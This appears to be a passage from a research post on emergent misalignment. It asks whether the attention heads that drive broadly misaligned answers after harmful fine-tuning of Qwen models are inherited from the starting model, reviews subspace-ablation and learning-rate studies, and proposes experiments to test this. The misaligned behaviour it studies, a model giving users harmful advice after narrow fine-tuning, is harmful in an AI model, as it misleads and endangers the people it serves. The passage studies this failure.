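Suppose a behaviour has strength y = Σaᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ is how strongly head i already influences it and bᵢ is a quantity that fine-tuning can change. A gradient step that increases y changes each bᵢ by ηaᵢ, where η is the learning rate, and so adds ηaᵢ² to y. If a is 10 for one head and 1 for all the others, that head adds 100 times as much to y as any other. The same head would contribute most in fine-tuning on any dataset that increases y.

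This convergence wouldn't require an attractor in training to bring the runs together, because they started from the same point. Fine-tuning also may not move a model very far. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* reports that image classifiers fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates can still have a straight low-loss path back to their starting model.

Nadaf found evidence that part of the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations defined a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

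Removing such a subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. The first intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training data, so it may have removed a more general ability, such as portraying a reckless character, rather than something specific to misalignment.

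Other details of Haseeb and Tahir's study could also have made their models more alike. All three training runs used the same optimiser seed. If that seed also set the adapters' random starting values, the adapters began with the same directions. The researchers also calculated each model's direction from the same answer pairs, all written by the medical model. The original model would probably have produced a similar direction from those pairs, so the three searches may have had nearly the same target from the start. A bias towards the medical model can't explain everything, though, because replacing the heads had the smallest effect in that model.

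The final comparison used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. For the medical model, the 95% interval for the advantage over random replacement ran from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points, so the true advantage could be very small.

Training itself may still favour broad misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument from other work that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one confined to the training subject. If so, runs from different starting points might converge on it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training away from the broad solution by varying the learning-rate schedule of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found no run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They couldn't tell whether the runs had reached one minimum or several that behave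 alike. Here too, all the runs started from the same model, so the experiment didn't test whether different starting points lead to the same solution.

### Testing independent starting models

To find out whether the shared heads are simply inherited, researchers would have to repeat the study with starting models that don't share an ancestor:

1. Train several language models of the same design from different random weights, using the same text and the same instruction training.
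2. Before any harmful fine-tuning, match the heads of these models by what they do on ordinary text, not by their numbers.
3. Fine-tune each model on the medical, financial and sports data with several seeds.
4. Rank the heads using new questions and answer pairs that none of these models wrote.
5. Compare the rankings of fine-tunes with the same starting model, then those of fine-tunes with different ones.

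If the top heads agree only among fine-tunes of the same starting model, the best explanation is inherited weights. If matched heads also rank highest in independent models, inherited weights can't be the reason, but shared training text or architecture still could be.

To test for an attractor in fine-tuning, researchers need to disturb the starting model. They could weaken the three common heads in the original Qwen model, fine-tune it on the harmful data and rank the heads again. If the weakened heads returned to the top of the ranking from several different starting strengths, training would be drawing the model towards that arrangement. If other heads ranked highest instead, the original agreement probably came from the starting model.

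Another check would take much less compute because it requires no new training. Researchers could rank the heads of the original Qwen model by how strongly each can move the state along the misalignment direction. If the three common heads already ranked highest, their importance would predate the harmful fine-tuning.
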